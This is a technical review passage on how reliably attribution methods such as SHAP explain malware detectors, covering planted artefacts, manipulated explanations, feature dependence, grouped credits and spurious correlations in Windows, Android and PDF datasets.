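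Passing would rule out only the worst failures, because a method's explanations can depend on the network's weights and still attribute most of a prediction to the wrong features.

### Planting a known artefact

All these tests are difficult mainly because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can get around this by training a detector to rely on evidence they have chosen. For example, they could write a fixed string into the overlay of nearly all the malicious training files and none of the benign ones. A good explanation method should then highlight those bytes when the detector flags a file that contains them.

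The researchers would first have to confirm that the detector learned the planted string, by removing it from malicious files and checking that their scores fall. If the detector didn't learn it, a method that ignored the string might be right. It would also help to plant a second string equally often in malicious and benign files as a control, because a method that highlights both strings is responding to unusual bytes rather than to what the detector uses.

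The closest experiment on Windows files is *Beyond the Wrapper*, which changed how many benign training files were packed and found that the top-ranked features changed too. This shows that the explanations depend on the training data, but the researchers didn't know beforehand which feature should rank first. Mohseni and colleagues added copies of existing features to EMBER-2018 while keeping the detectors fixed, to test whether SHAP would shift attribution to inputs that the detectors don't use.

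A planted string is also easy for an explanation method to find, because it is short, occurs in one place and separates the classes almost perfectly. A method that finds it might still miss evidence spread across hundreds of weak features, which a detector such as a tree ensemble trained on EMBER can combine.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

The tests so far do not cover deliberate attempts to deceive the analyst. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys attacks that change an explanation by altering the input, the training data or the model itself. The altered explanation can then mislead an audit. The survey also reports that combining several explanation methods makes some attacks on the input harder.

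LIME and KernelSHAP explain a prediction by running the model on unrealistic, altered copies of the input. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built a model that detects these copies and treats them differently from real data. The model can then rely on a feature its owner wants to hide while the explanation shows something harmless. The attack suits a dishonest developer more than a malware author, who can't normally replace the detector.

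Other attacks change only the input. They search for a small change that keeps the verdict but produces an explanation the attacker has chosen, or one that changes the verdict but keeps the old explanation. These attacks were designed for images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. An Android feature is either present or absent, and changing an instruction can break the program. Warnecke and colleagues thought the attacks could be adapted but left that to further research. They gave all six explanation methods their lowest robustness rating based on earlier work, not on attacks they ran.

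*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) later showed that attackers can manipulate both the verdict and the explanation of an Android malware classifier. The attackers modified the model so that a hidden trigger in a malicious app made the verdict benign. The explanation then highlighted benign features, whatever signs of malware the app contained. An analyst who checked the explanation would have found support for the wrong verdict.

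None of these studies shows the same on Windows executables. It may be easier there than on Android in one respect, because an attacker can often fill a PE file's slack bytes and overlay with arbitrary bytes without breaking the program. Canale changed verdicts by appending bytes chosen with the network's gradients, and an attacker could in principle choose them to steer the explanation as well. The attacker would have less control over explanations of detectors built on engineered features, since an appended byte changes the file size, the histograms and often several other features at once.

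## Why can SHAP credit a feature that the detector never uses?

SHAP with a conditional value function can credit an unused feature if that feature helps to predict the ones the detector does use. This function averages the detector's score over files that share a feature's value, so any feature that correlates with the score can shift the average and receive credit. The interventional value function changes only the detector's inputs, so a feature that the detector ignores has no effect on the score and gets no credit.

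The features of a Windows program overlap heavily, so the choice of version matters more here than in many other fields. Mohseni and colleagues argue that the overlap makes both versions unreliable, and support this with four proofs and an experiment on EMBER. The proofs are mostly sound, but the experiment probably measured something else.

### From shared origins to unreliable credits

Shapley's theorem does not specify the value function, so an analyst has to choose one, along with which features or groups of features to credit and which background files to use. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function to be often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis.

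The features of a PE file are not independent. Packing a program, for example, changes four groups of them at once: it raises section entropy, flattens the byte histogram, removes most readable strings and usually shrinks the import table. Features also vary together depending on the compiler and the malware family.

Interventional SHAP ignores these connections. It keeps some features of the explained file and copies the rest from background files. If $C$ is the set of groups it keeps and $\bar C$ the set it replaces, then over many explained files the mixtures follow the distribution

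$$Q_C = P(X_C)\,P(X_{\bar C})$$

Real files follow the joint distribution $P(X_C, X_{\bar C})$, which equals $Q_C$ only if the two sets of features are independent. They are dependent, so the detector scores mixtures that are not distributed like real programs. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that no real executable would produce these mixtures, and that the credits partly reflect how the detector behaves on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

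The proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong. When features are dependent, the mixtures contain some combinations too often or too rarely, but those combinations may also occur in real files. In the 44-file collection used earlier to explain SHAP, three files have both high entropy and a zero checksum. Mixing the two features at random would produce that combination about a third as often, but every possible mixture matches some real file.

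Impossible mixtures arise when one feature is calculated from others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If SHAP keeps the first two and replaces the third, the third will almost certainly no longer equal their product. EMBER similarly stores the number of imported functions in one feature group and the hashed function names in another, so a mixture can pair a count of 200 with an empty list. Mohseni and colleagues did not measure how common such contradictions are or how much they change the credits.

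Conditional SHAP avoids these mixtures but has problems of its own, which the other three proofs concern.

### How one duplicate halves a credit

Suppose a detector uses only section entropy, and a file's entropy raises the file's score 0.6 above the average. If the table has no other columns, entropy gets a credit of 0.6. Now suppose the table gains an exact copy of the entropy column, but the detector doesn't change.

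Under the conditional rule, knowing either column reveals the other. Whichever comes first raises the expected score by the full 0.6, and the second adds nothing. Each column comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3. With three copies there are four columns, each comes first in a quarter of the orders, and the credit for the original falls to 0.15. For $m$ columns with the same information, each gets

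$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{m}$$

The columns don't have to be identical, as long as each one determines the others, as a file's size in bytes and its exact size in kilobytes do. The total remains 0.6, but the column that the detector uses falls in the ranking while columns it doesn't use rise.

The $1/m$ rule is exact only if the detector uses nothing else. Kumar and colleagues worked out what happens when it also uses a second feature, and their formula can be applied to the two-feature detector from the 44-file example. Its conditional values are 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.8 with only high entropy known, 0.5 with only the zero checksum known, and 0.9 with both. Copying the entropy column changes the credits as follows:

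| Column | Credit before copying | Credit after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.500 | 0.267 |
| Copy of entropy | – | 0.267 |
| Checksum | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Entropy loses slightly less than half its credit, and the checksum also loses some, although it wasn't copied. The checksum adds 0.3 to the score when it comes first but only 0.1 when it comes after entropy, and it comes first less often when there are two entropy columns. Adding a redundant feature can therefore lower the credit of an unrelated one.

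### Credit for a proxy, with either sign

Exact copies are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the detector uses only entropy, and the table also contains the linker version $R$, which the detector ignores but which tends to go with high entropy. If the linker version comes first, it changes the expected score from the overall average to the average among files with that version. If it comes second, it adds nothing, because the entropy already determines the score. The credit is the mean of the two:

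$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)$$

If the overall average is 0.5 and the average among files with this linker version is 0.8, the unused feature gets a credit of +0.15. In another collection, the overall average might also be 0.5, but files with this linker version might average 0.3. The credit is then −0.10, even though the detector and the file are the same. The first collection might contain a malware family whose authors use this linker and pack their files, and the second might contain a lot of ordinary unpacked software built with it.

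This is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the rule applies to the value function, not to the detector. The value function here is the conditional average, which the linker version does change, so the linker version counts as a contributor. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector uses every feature that gets credit.

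Both credits correctly describe what the linker version predicts in their collections, although Mohseni and colleagues count the change of sign as a failure. The credits mislead only if an analyst takes +0.15 to mean that the detector counts the linker version as evidence of malware.

Interventional credits can also change sign when the data change. For a linear model, according to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the interventional credit is

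$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value and $\mu_i$ its background average. If a detector gives larger files a higher score, a 3 MB file gets a positive credit for size against a background that averages 2 MB and a negative one against a background that averages 5 MB. The difference is that this detector really does use file size.

### How dependent are the feature groups?

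Mohseni and colleagues measured dependence in three datasets. For EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, they calculated the mean absolute correlation between every pair of feature groups. In both datasets, the byte histogram, byte-entropy histogram and strings form a cluster, with weaker correlations to the section and header groups. The correlations within the cluster are stronger in BODMAS, most clearly between the histogram and the strings.

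This is expected, since all three groups summarise the same bytes. It supports the premise that the groups are not independent, but it doesn't show that one group nearly determines another, which the $1/m$ result requires.

Mohseni and colleagues measured interaction information on EMBER-2024 and found, as noted earlier, that pairs of feature groups together carry up to 0.2 bits that neither group carries alone. They take this as evidence that interventional SHAP produces unrealistic mixtures of these groups.

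Features can be informative in combination without depending on each other. Suppose the label is 1 when two fair coins land on different sides and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it, so the interaction information is one bit. Because the coins are independent, every mixture that interventional SHAP makes from them is as realistic as the original data. The EMBER-2024 result suggests that the feature groups are informative in combination, but it doesn't show how strongly they depend on one another.

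The change of measure also makes the datasets hard to compare. Mohseni and colleagues contrast redundancy in the two older datasets with interaction in the newest. Ordinary correlation can't detect this kind of interaction, as they acknowledge, so the older datasets may contain it too.

### Did the duplication experiment keep the detector fixed?

Mohseni and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on EMBER-2018, each with an AUC of 0.990, to test the dilution result. They then added exact copies of existing features and measured how much credit the originals lost.

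For LightGBM, the total credit of 20 copied features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5% compared with a predicted 50%. In a longer series with up to 100 added copies per feature group, the loss settled at 40–50%, with a mean of 44.6%.

XGBoost's results were erratic. The mean loss of credit was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some groups lost more than 80–90%, while in others the original features briefly gained credit after being copied.

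Mohseni and colleagues write that they held the detectors fixed, as the proof requires. But they also explain the LightGBM plateau by saying that further copies "enter few or no splits", and they attribute the XGBoost results to how it chooses between identical columns when building trees. A tree gets its splits during training, so a trained detector can't have any on a column added later. They therefore seem to have retrained the detectors with the copies included, though they never describe doing so.

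Retraining would undermine the test because it can produce the same loss for a different reason. The table shows the possibilities for a feature that has one exact copy and an original credit of 0.6.

| Calculation | Credit for the original | Credit for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, same detector | 0.6 | 0 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, same trees | 0.6 | 0 |
| Exact conditional SHAP, same detector | 0.3 | 0.3 |
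| Interventional SHAP, retrained detector that uses both columns equally | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first row follows from a proof in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that any number of players who never contribute leave the other players' Shapley values unchanged. For the second row, Kumar and colleagues note that TreeSHAP can't credit a feature absent from the trees, because the trees contain no information about its distribution. Both common forms of TreeSHAP would therefore have shown no loss if the detector had really stayed the same.

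That leaves the explanations in the last two rows. Exact conditional SHAP is hard to estimate, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also notes, and Mohseni and colleagues don't describe estimating it for this experiment. The retrained detector in the last row is the simpler explanation.

The numbers also fit this explanation better. Under the exact conditional rule, identical columns are interchangeable, so they must get equal credit. In the experiment, however, the copies received 2.262 in total, about 10% more than the originals kept. Trees that split sometimes on one column and sometimes on the other could easily produce this difference.

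If the longer series added repeated copies of the same features, the plateau is further evidence, because the conditional rule would then predict a 99% loss with 100 copies of a feature, far above the observed 40–50%. Mohseni and colleagues explain the gap by saying the trees effectively use only about two versions of each feature. Their explanation is about what the detector learned, not how SHAP divides credit among the features of a fixed detector.

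They also point out that predictive performance did not change, but this can't show that the detector stayed the same. An exact copy contains no new information, so a retrained detector should perform about as well as the old one.

If they did retrain, the lower credits accurately describe the new detector. The practical lesson is then that a detector trained on redundant columns may divide its reliance among them, so each column gets modest credit even if the underlying property matters a great deal. XGBoost's results suggest that the division can be quite arbitrary. A clean test would leave the trees unchanged, add the copied columns only to the table that SHAP uses, and compare the two value functions on a detector with few enough features to estimate the conditional averages well.

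### True to the model or true to the data

The obvious reply to the proofs about conditional SHAP is to use the interventional version, which always gives unused features zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi made this case years before the malware paper, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, of which the model used only three. Conditional SHAP also credited the other seven, while a version that replaces unknown features with fixed baseline values gave them no credit.

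Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional SHAP can fail when exact matches are rare. If every one of a file's values is unique in the dataset, any single feature identifies the file and its score. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whether the detector uses it or not. With 2,381 features and a score difference of 0.6, each would get about 0.00025. Some EMBER features, such as file size and section entropy, often take values that few other files share exactly. Averaging over similar files instead of exact matches reduces the problem, but the credits then depend on how similar the files have to be.

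Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version of SHAP on causal grounds. They distinguish the properties of the real object from the numbers entered into the model. A program's entropy and checksum may be related because of how its developer built it, but entering a different checksum doesn't change the entropy value. To learn what an input does, they argue, we should set its value and draw the other inputs from their usual distribution, as interventional SHAP does. This doesn't require knowing how the features are related in the world. On this view, a combination of feature values that no real file could have is still a legitimate test, because the detector computes a score for it.

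Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite position, warning that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. But they judge correctness by the conditional Shapley value, so their warning is less persuasive to someone who rejects that standard.

Kumar and colleagues raise a harder objection to answer, which is that interventional credits depend on properties of a model that have nothing to do with what it learned from its data. Suppose two columns are equal in every real file. One detector uses the first column, another uses the second, and a third uses their average. All three give every real file the same score, but interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the first column for the first detector, all of it to the second column for the second detector,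 and half to each column for the third. Conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly for all three detectors.

The difference between these three matters once an attacker finds a way to change one column without the other, even if it seems unimportant for understanding how a detector treats ordinary files. Malware authors deliberately produce unusual files, so an input that looks unrealistic today may turn up later. This is a reason to prefer interventional credits in security, but it doesn't justify using mixtures of feature values that no file could have, such as an import count that contradicts the import list.

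Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. In one experiment, they used a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features with both versions and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell far more when they used the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't change its prediction. Still, a rejected applicant needs to know which changes would lower the predicted risk.

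The conditional version did better in their other main experiment. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned some credit to genes the model had dropped.

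Chen and colleagues got similar results with interventional SHAP after switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Credit can therefore spread across correlated features because of how the model is fitted, as may also happen when a tree ensemble is retrained with copied columns.

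An analyst who wants to know whether a detector relies on signature certificates needs the interventional version of SHAP, like the loan applicant. Someone who wants to know which features accompany malware in a collection is closer to the geneticist, and might do better to study the data directly. Neither version can show that a feature expresses malicious behaviour, because both use only the feature table and the detector's scores. Mohseni and colleagues are right about this, and their advice to state the data distribution behind a SHAP analysis applies to both versions.

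Chen and colleagues suggest that credit for unused features could help an audit by revealing a model's indirect reliance on a feature that someone had deliberately removed. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index as an input, and conditional SHAP still credited body mass index because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. A malware researcher could check in the same way whether a detector trained without time stamps still relies on them indirectly through other fields. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

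Another option is to report both effects. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits a feature's credit into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependence between features. In the linker example, all of the +0.15 would come from dependence.

For tree ensembles, the standard software uses TreeSHAP, and neither of its variants credits a feature that appears in no tree. But the path-dependent variant can credit a feature that the trees test even if the test never affects the score. Suppose a tree tests the linker version and then entropy, and both branches of the first test give the same score for the same entropy, so the linker version never changes the result. When only the linker version is known, the algorithm follows one branch and averages over the training files there. In the earlier example, this gives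 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the linker version again receives a credit of +0.15.

### Crediting whole groups

If SHAP divides credit among related columns, one remedy is to treat those columns as a single player. Aas and colleagues proposed explaining predictions by groups of dependent variables, and Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula directly to the groups in *groupShapley*. Each group is then either entirely known or entirely unknown. EMBER's eight original groups have only 256 subsets, so the calculation can include all of them, but it still requires an estimate of the detector's average score for each subset.

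Grouping solves the duplication problem if the copies are in the same group. In the two-feature example, entropy and its copy together get 0.50 and the checksum gets 0.20, just as before copying. Without grouping, the separate credits for entropy and its copy add up to 0.533, and the checksum gets 0.167.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the groups are independent and the model adds up a separate score for each group. In their simulations with ten features, the gap between the approaches grew with the correlation between features when the model was linear. When a non-linear model combined features from different groups, the gap was large even without correlation. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, compared the approaches on census data, using a random forest with four categorical variables.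 The approaches ranked the variables differently in 10% of 5,000 cases. Elastic's group totals for EMBER are sums of separate credits, so they may also differ from true group credits.

Groups can still depend on each other, so under the conditional rule, a group that the detector ignores can get credit because it is correlated with a group that the detector uses. The clusters in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS make this likely for the byte histogram, byte-entropy and string groups. The interventional version still mixes groups from different files, and Mohseni and colleagues' proof about unrealistic mixtures already applies to whole groups.

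An analyst could reduce the problem by merging the three groups that summarise the same bytes and moving the import count into the same group as the import names. Weaker links to the headers and sections would remain, however, and merging everything related would eventually put the whole file in one group, which would get all the credit and explain nothing. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest comparing several groupings of the same prediction.

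Larger groups also hide details. If a merged group of byte and string features gets a credit of +0.4, the analyst can't tell whether the detector responded to compressed data or to a web address in plain text.

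## When is a highlighted feature spurious, and when is it useful indirect evidence?

If a perfectly faithful attribution shows that a detector treats a zero checksum as a sign of malware, an analyst still has to decide whether that is a fault. The answer depends on the definition of "spurious".

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that judged spuriousness by causation. More often, researchers asked whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does harm (80) or whether a person would use it (53).

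Bell and Wang also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be dependable. The moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tide, so brightness helps to predict the tide without causing it. Much of the evidence in a PE file is indirect in the same way. A missing signature doesn't make a program malicious, but an author who wants to stay anonymous has a reason not to sign it.

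*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives a formal definition. An attribute $a$ and a label $y$ form a data artefact if

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

in the training data. Taken literally, this covers every informative feature, including code that encrypts somebody's documents, so someone must first decide which attributes to suspect. The study's other distinction is more useful here. A dataset can contain many artefacts, and a trained model may use only some of them. Counting how often a feature occurs in each class can find the artefacts, while attribution gives evidence about which ones the model uses.

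### Three tests

Studies of malware detectors apply three main tests, often without naming them.

Under the expert test, a feature is spurious if people who know the file format see no link between it and malicious behaviour. Perasso and colleagues used this test to choose the regions they counted against a network. The test needs no new data, but experts can disagree.

Under the transfer test, a feature is spurious if its association with the label fails on files from another source or period. This is close to what a user of the detector cares about. However, no correlation holds in every collection, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which collections they mean.

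Under the change test, a feature is spurious if someone can alter it without changing the program's behaviour. The test suits security because attackers make such changes. But if it is applied strictly, nearly every feature a static detector uses is spurious. Malware can hide its imports by looking up functions at run time, and a packer hides the original code. It is more useful to ask how much work a change takes and what the attacker gives up by making it.

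No study has run all three tests on the same features. The table applies them to four features using the evidence available.

| Feature | Do experts see a link to malicious behaviour? | Does the association carry over to other files? | Can it change while behaviour stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich header | Hardly: it shows that the developer used Microsoft's linker | Probably not: it depends on the build tools in the collection | Yes |
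| Zero checksum | Indirectly: analysts have long used invalid checksums as a clue | Unknown | Yes |
| Certificate | Indirectly: a valid signature identifies a developer | Partly: it held for packed and unpacked benign files in one collection | The bytes can, but a valid signature is hard to get |
| High entropy | Indirectly: packing hides code, but honest developers pack too | Only if packing is similarly common in both collections | Yes, but unpacking exposes the code |

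The Rich header is the least reliable of these features. Coull and Gardner's networks seemed to treat it as a sign of a benign file, while Canale's networks flagged many benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler. Canale's result concerns compiler traces in general, but it suggests that a network could also treat the Rich header as a sign of malware. Windows ignores the header, so an attacker can delete it or copy one from another program.

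The checksum passes Coull and Gardner's version of the expert test, because they count it among the features that experts would have engineered by hand. It fails the change test, because an attacker only has to calculate the right number and write it into the field. Drivers are unlikely to have a wrong checksum anyway, since Windows won't load a driver that has one.

Whether a highlighted certificate is useful evidence depends on whether the detector checks the signature's validity or only reads the certificate's bytes. A valid signature is hard to fake because it is tied to the file's contents and to a developer's key. A raw-byte network or an n-gram model doesn't verify the signature and can only recognise the certificate's bytes, which an attacker can paste into the overlay of any program. Windows would reject the copied signature, but the detector might still score the program as less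 likely to be malicious.

High entropy is the clearest example of a feature whose usefulness depends on the dataset. When *Beyond the Wrapper* raised the share of packed benign files, the detectors began relying on other features. An attacker can lower a file's entropy by leaving it unpacked, but that exposes code that antivirus signatures may match.

### Evidence that works until habits change

A feature that has nothing to do with what a program does can still be useful evidence if it is more common in one class than in the other. If a feature occurs in a share $p$ of malware and a share $q$ of benign files, finding it multiplies the odds that a file is malware by $p/q$.

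Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, provide figures for the time stamp in the COFF header, which should record when a developer compiled the program. Malware authors sometimes falsify it to hide when they were working. Raff and Kapoor called a time stamp "obviously bad" if it was zero, more than a day later than the file's first sighting, before 1995, in 2030 or later, or identical in at least 1,000 files. They then counted such time stamps in EMBER2024:

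| Files | Benign with a bad time stamp | Malicious with a bad time stamp | Change in the odds of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 24.2% | 45.4% | × 1.9 |
| Later test period | 32.6% | 47.9% | × 1.5 |

Many bad time stamps have innocent explanations. Some developers replace the time with a fixed value so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Others compile on a virtual machine restored with an old clock setting. By Raff and Kapoor's own counts, a bad time stamp was nearly twice as common in malware as in benign files during the training period, although they describe time stamp problems as essentially equally prevalent in both classes. A bad time stamp is therefore weak evidence of malware. If 1% of all files are malicious, it raises the probability that a file is malicious to about 1.9%.

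Ten independent clues of this strength would together raise the probability from 1% to about 85%. But clues in a PE file are seldom independent. If packing caused four suspicious features, the four together may provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

The last column of the table also shows that such evidence can weaken over time. Bad time stamps were weaker evidence in the later period, mainly because they had become more common in benign files. This can happen without attackers reacting to a detector, but attackers can speed it up, especially when a clue is as easy to remove as a zero checksum. A detector can still use metadata well if its developers keep testing it on new files and retrain it when the associations change.

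### Ten common pitfalls

The best-known guide to these problems comes from Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. Six of the papers were about malware detection, and the others covered topics such as network attacks and software vulnerabilities. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favour. They looked for ten pitfalls:

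| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the files a detector will meet | Compare several datasets, avoid mixing incompatible sources, and state the limits |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | Check samples by hand and allow for noisy labels |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | Set test data aside early and respect dates |
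| Spurious correlations | Artefacts separate the classes | Explain the model and compare what it learned with its purpose |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | Use a separate validation set |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simpler or established methods | Include simple models and methods without learning |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figures hide practical weaknesses | Choose measures that fit the intended use |
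| Base rate fallacy | Readers overlook how rare attacks are | Report precision and recall, and discuss false alarms |
| Lab-only evaluation | Tests don't resemble real use | Approximate real conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the model itself | Test against an attacker who adapts |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. Threat models, lab-only evaluation and performance measures were each a problem in more than half. The reviewers found spurious correlations throughout the experiments of 20% of the papers. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewers often couldn't judge this when a paper didn't try to explain its model. The papers discussed only 22% of all the pitfall instances.

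Arp and colleagues also sent a survey to 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies. All respondents accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall. On average, they agreed with 63% of the reviewers' findings.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a later review involving some of the same researchers, covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. Each paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. Spurious correlations affected 22 papers, although the reviewers called them likely rather than certain in 17 of these. The two reviews cover different fields, and none of the newer review's six topics is malware detection. They also use different lists of pitfalls, so the figures don't establish whether practice has improved.

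According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), conference checks of code and data focus on rerunning the experiments and often miss such flaws. The study examines whether language models can find signs of the pitfalls in a paper's text. This could make reviews faster, but it can't reveal a bias in the data if the text contains no sign of it.

### When the source of a file gives away its label

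Arp and colleagues demonstrated both sampling bias and spurious correlations in Android malware detection. Researchers often take apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, the official store, but among those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners, about 70% come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this will probably end up with benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

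To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the second added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained two linear detectors on each:

| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (permissions, addresses and other features) | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
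| DREBIN | Malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS (instruction sequences) | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS | Malware caught | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed because most of the apps are benign, so a detector that labeled every app benign would already be right 91% of the time. The problem is much clearer in the share of malware caught.

The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. Arp and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to recognise where apps came from. Attribution is very good at exposing this kind of shortcut because anyone can tell from the feature's name what it refers to.

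But that address can't explain the whole drop. OPSEQS reads instructions, which contain no web addresses, yet its detection rate for malware fell even more. Its instruction sequences may also reveal the market an app came from, or malware on Google Play may be harder to detect because it has to get past Google's checks. The experiment changed both the malware and its source, so it can't separate these explanations.

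The best-known Windows example of a spurious feature is the "from Microsoft" effect, which Raff and colleagues found in models whose benign training files came mostly from a clean installation of Windows. In an n-gram model, the shortcut appeared as pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation". A raw-byte network might learn the same shortcut from the layout of slack bytes in the files, and a heatmap would then highlight only some zeros.

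Attribution can also fail to expose a spurious feature if the training and test files share the same sampling bias. Suppose all the benign files in both sets come from Windows folders. The string "Microsoft Corporation" then separates benign files from malware equally well in both. A deletion test would correctly confirm that the detector uses the string, and an expert might find it reasonable to trust software from a well-known company. Neither check would reveal that the detector flags harmless programs from other publishers.

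Raff and colleagues tested MalConv on public files as well as the antivirus company's own test set, which could share a collection bias with the training data. They therefore considered the results on the public files more interesting. The same caution applies to the files chosen for explanation, such as the Windows-only benign files that Perasso and colleagues used.

Another experiment by Arp and colleagues tested models that identify programmers by their coding style. Researchers often test such models on entries to a programming contest, where many contestants paste their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never uses. Removing this unused code from the test files reduced the accuracy of two models by 48%. After retraining without it, accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than at the start. The models had relied heavily on the templates but could do almost as well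 with other evidence. A list of top features could have included the templates without showing that this other evidence was available.

### Artefacts in Android and PDF detectors

Warnecke and colleagues found unexpected features in all four of their security datasets. The three Android features mentioned earlier (touchscreen support, a launcher entry and the internet permission) marked several apps as benign, although all three are also common in malware. The researchers conclude that the combination is an artefact of the dataset, but they don't report how often it occurs in each class.

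For malicious apps, the same explanation methods highlighted features that fit the malware's behaviour. One was the permission to send text messages, which the FakeInstaller family uses to run up charges on premium numbers. In the network that reads instructions, the methods highlighted an identical sequence in every GoldDream sample, from a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

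This difference between the classes may be hard to avoid. An analyst can name things that malware does, but no particular behaviour makes a program benign. A detector that looks for positive evidence of harmlessness is therefore likely to find traces of where the program came from or how its developer built it, such as a Google Play link or the use of Microsoft's linker.

The PDF detector used a mixture of sensible and puzzling evidence. The table shows how often some of the features ranked highest by integrated gradients occur in each class:

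| Feature | Counts towards | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript elements | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailer sections | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average position of pages | Malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fonts | Benign | 98.4% | 20.8% |

JavaScript in a PDF is strong evidence of malware. It multiplies the odds by about 15, and experts expect to see it because malicious PDFs often use it. Warnecke and colleagues still find the result unsatisfying because an attacker could disguise or avoid the JavaScript. A detector that relies on a feature experts expect can therefore still be easy to evade.

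Trailer sections barely change the odds, and a page position recorded in every file can't separate the classes. The page position may rank high because of an all-zero baseline, which would let a feature present in every document receive credit, much as the constant bytes of the DOS header can in MalConv. It helps to count how often such a feature occurs in each class before treating it as a shortcut.

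### Wrong labels and leaked information

Most malware datasets take their labels from antivirus products, whose verdicts can be inconsistent and change over time. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until the labels settle and checking some of them by hand, for example by investigating false alarms. They also warn against removing doubtful files from the test data, because a detector will have to classify such files in practice. The first EMBER dataset deliberately left out doubtful files by setting strict thresholds for both labels.

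Attribution can help find individual labeling mistakes. If a detector flags a file labeled benign because it contains the address of a known criminal server, the label should be rechecked. Systematic mistakes are harder to find. Suppose antivirus products wrongly flag many packed programs. A detector trained on their verdicts will learn to associate high entropy with malware, and an accurate attribution will show this. But the detector will appear correct because the test labels come from the same products.

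Attribution can detect some forms of data snooping but not others. If a feature table accidentally includes the number of antivirus products that flagged each file, that column should appear at the top of the ranking. Tuning a model on its test files leaves no such trace, and neither does mixing old and new files before dividing them into training and test sets. After such mixing, the detector may recognise a malware campaign from files that didn't exist at the time the detector is supposed to represent, but the attributions will show only ordinary strings and imports.

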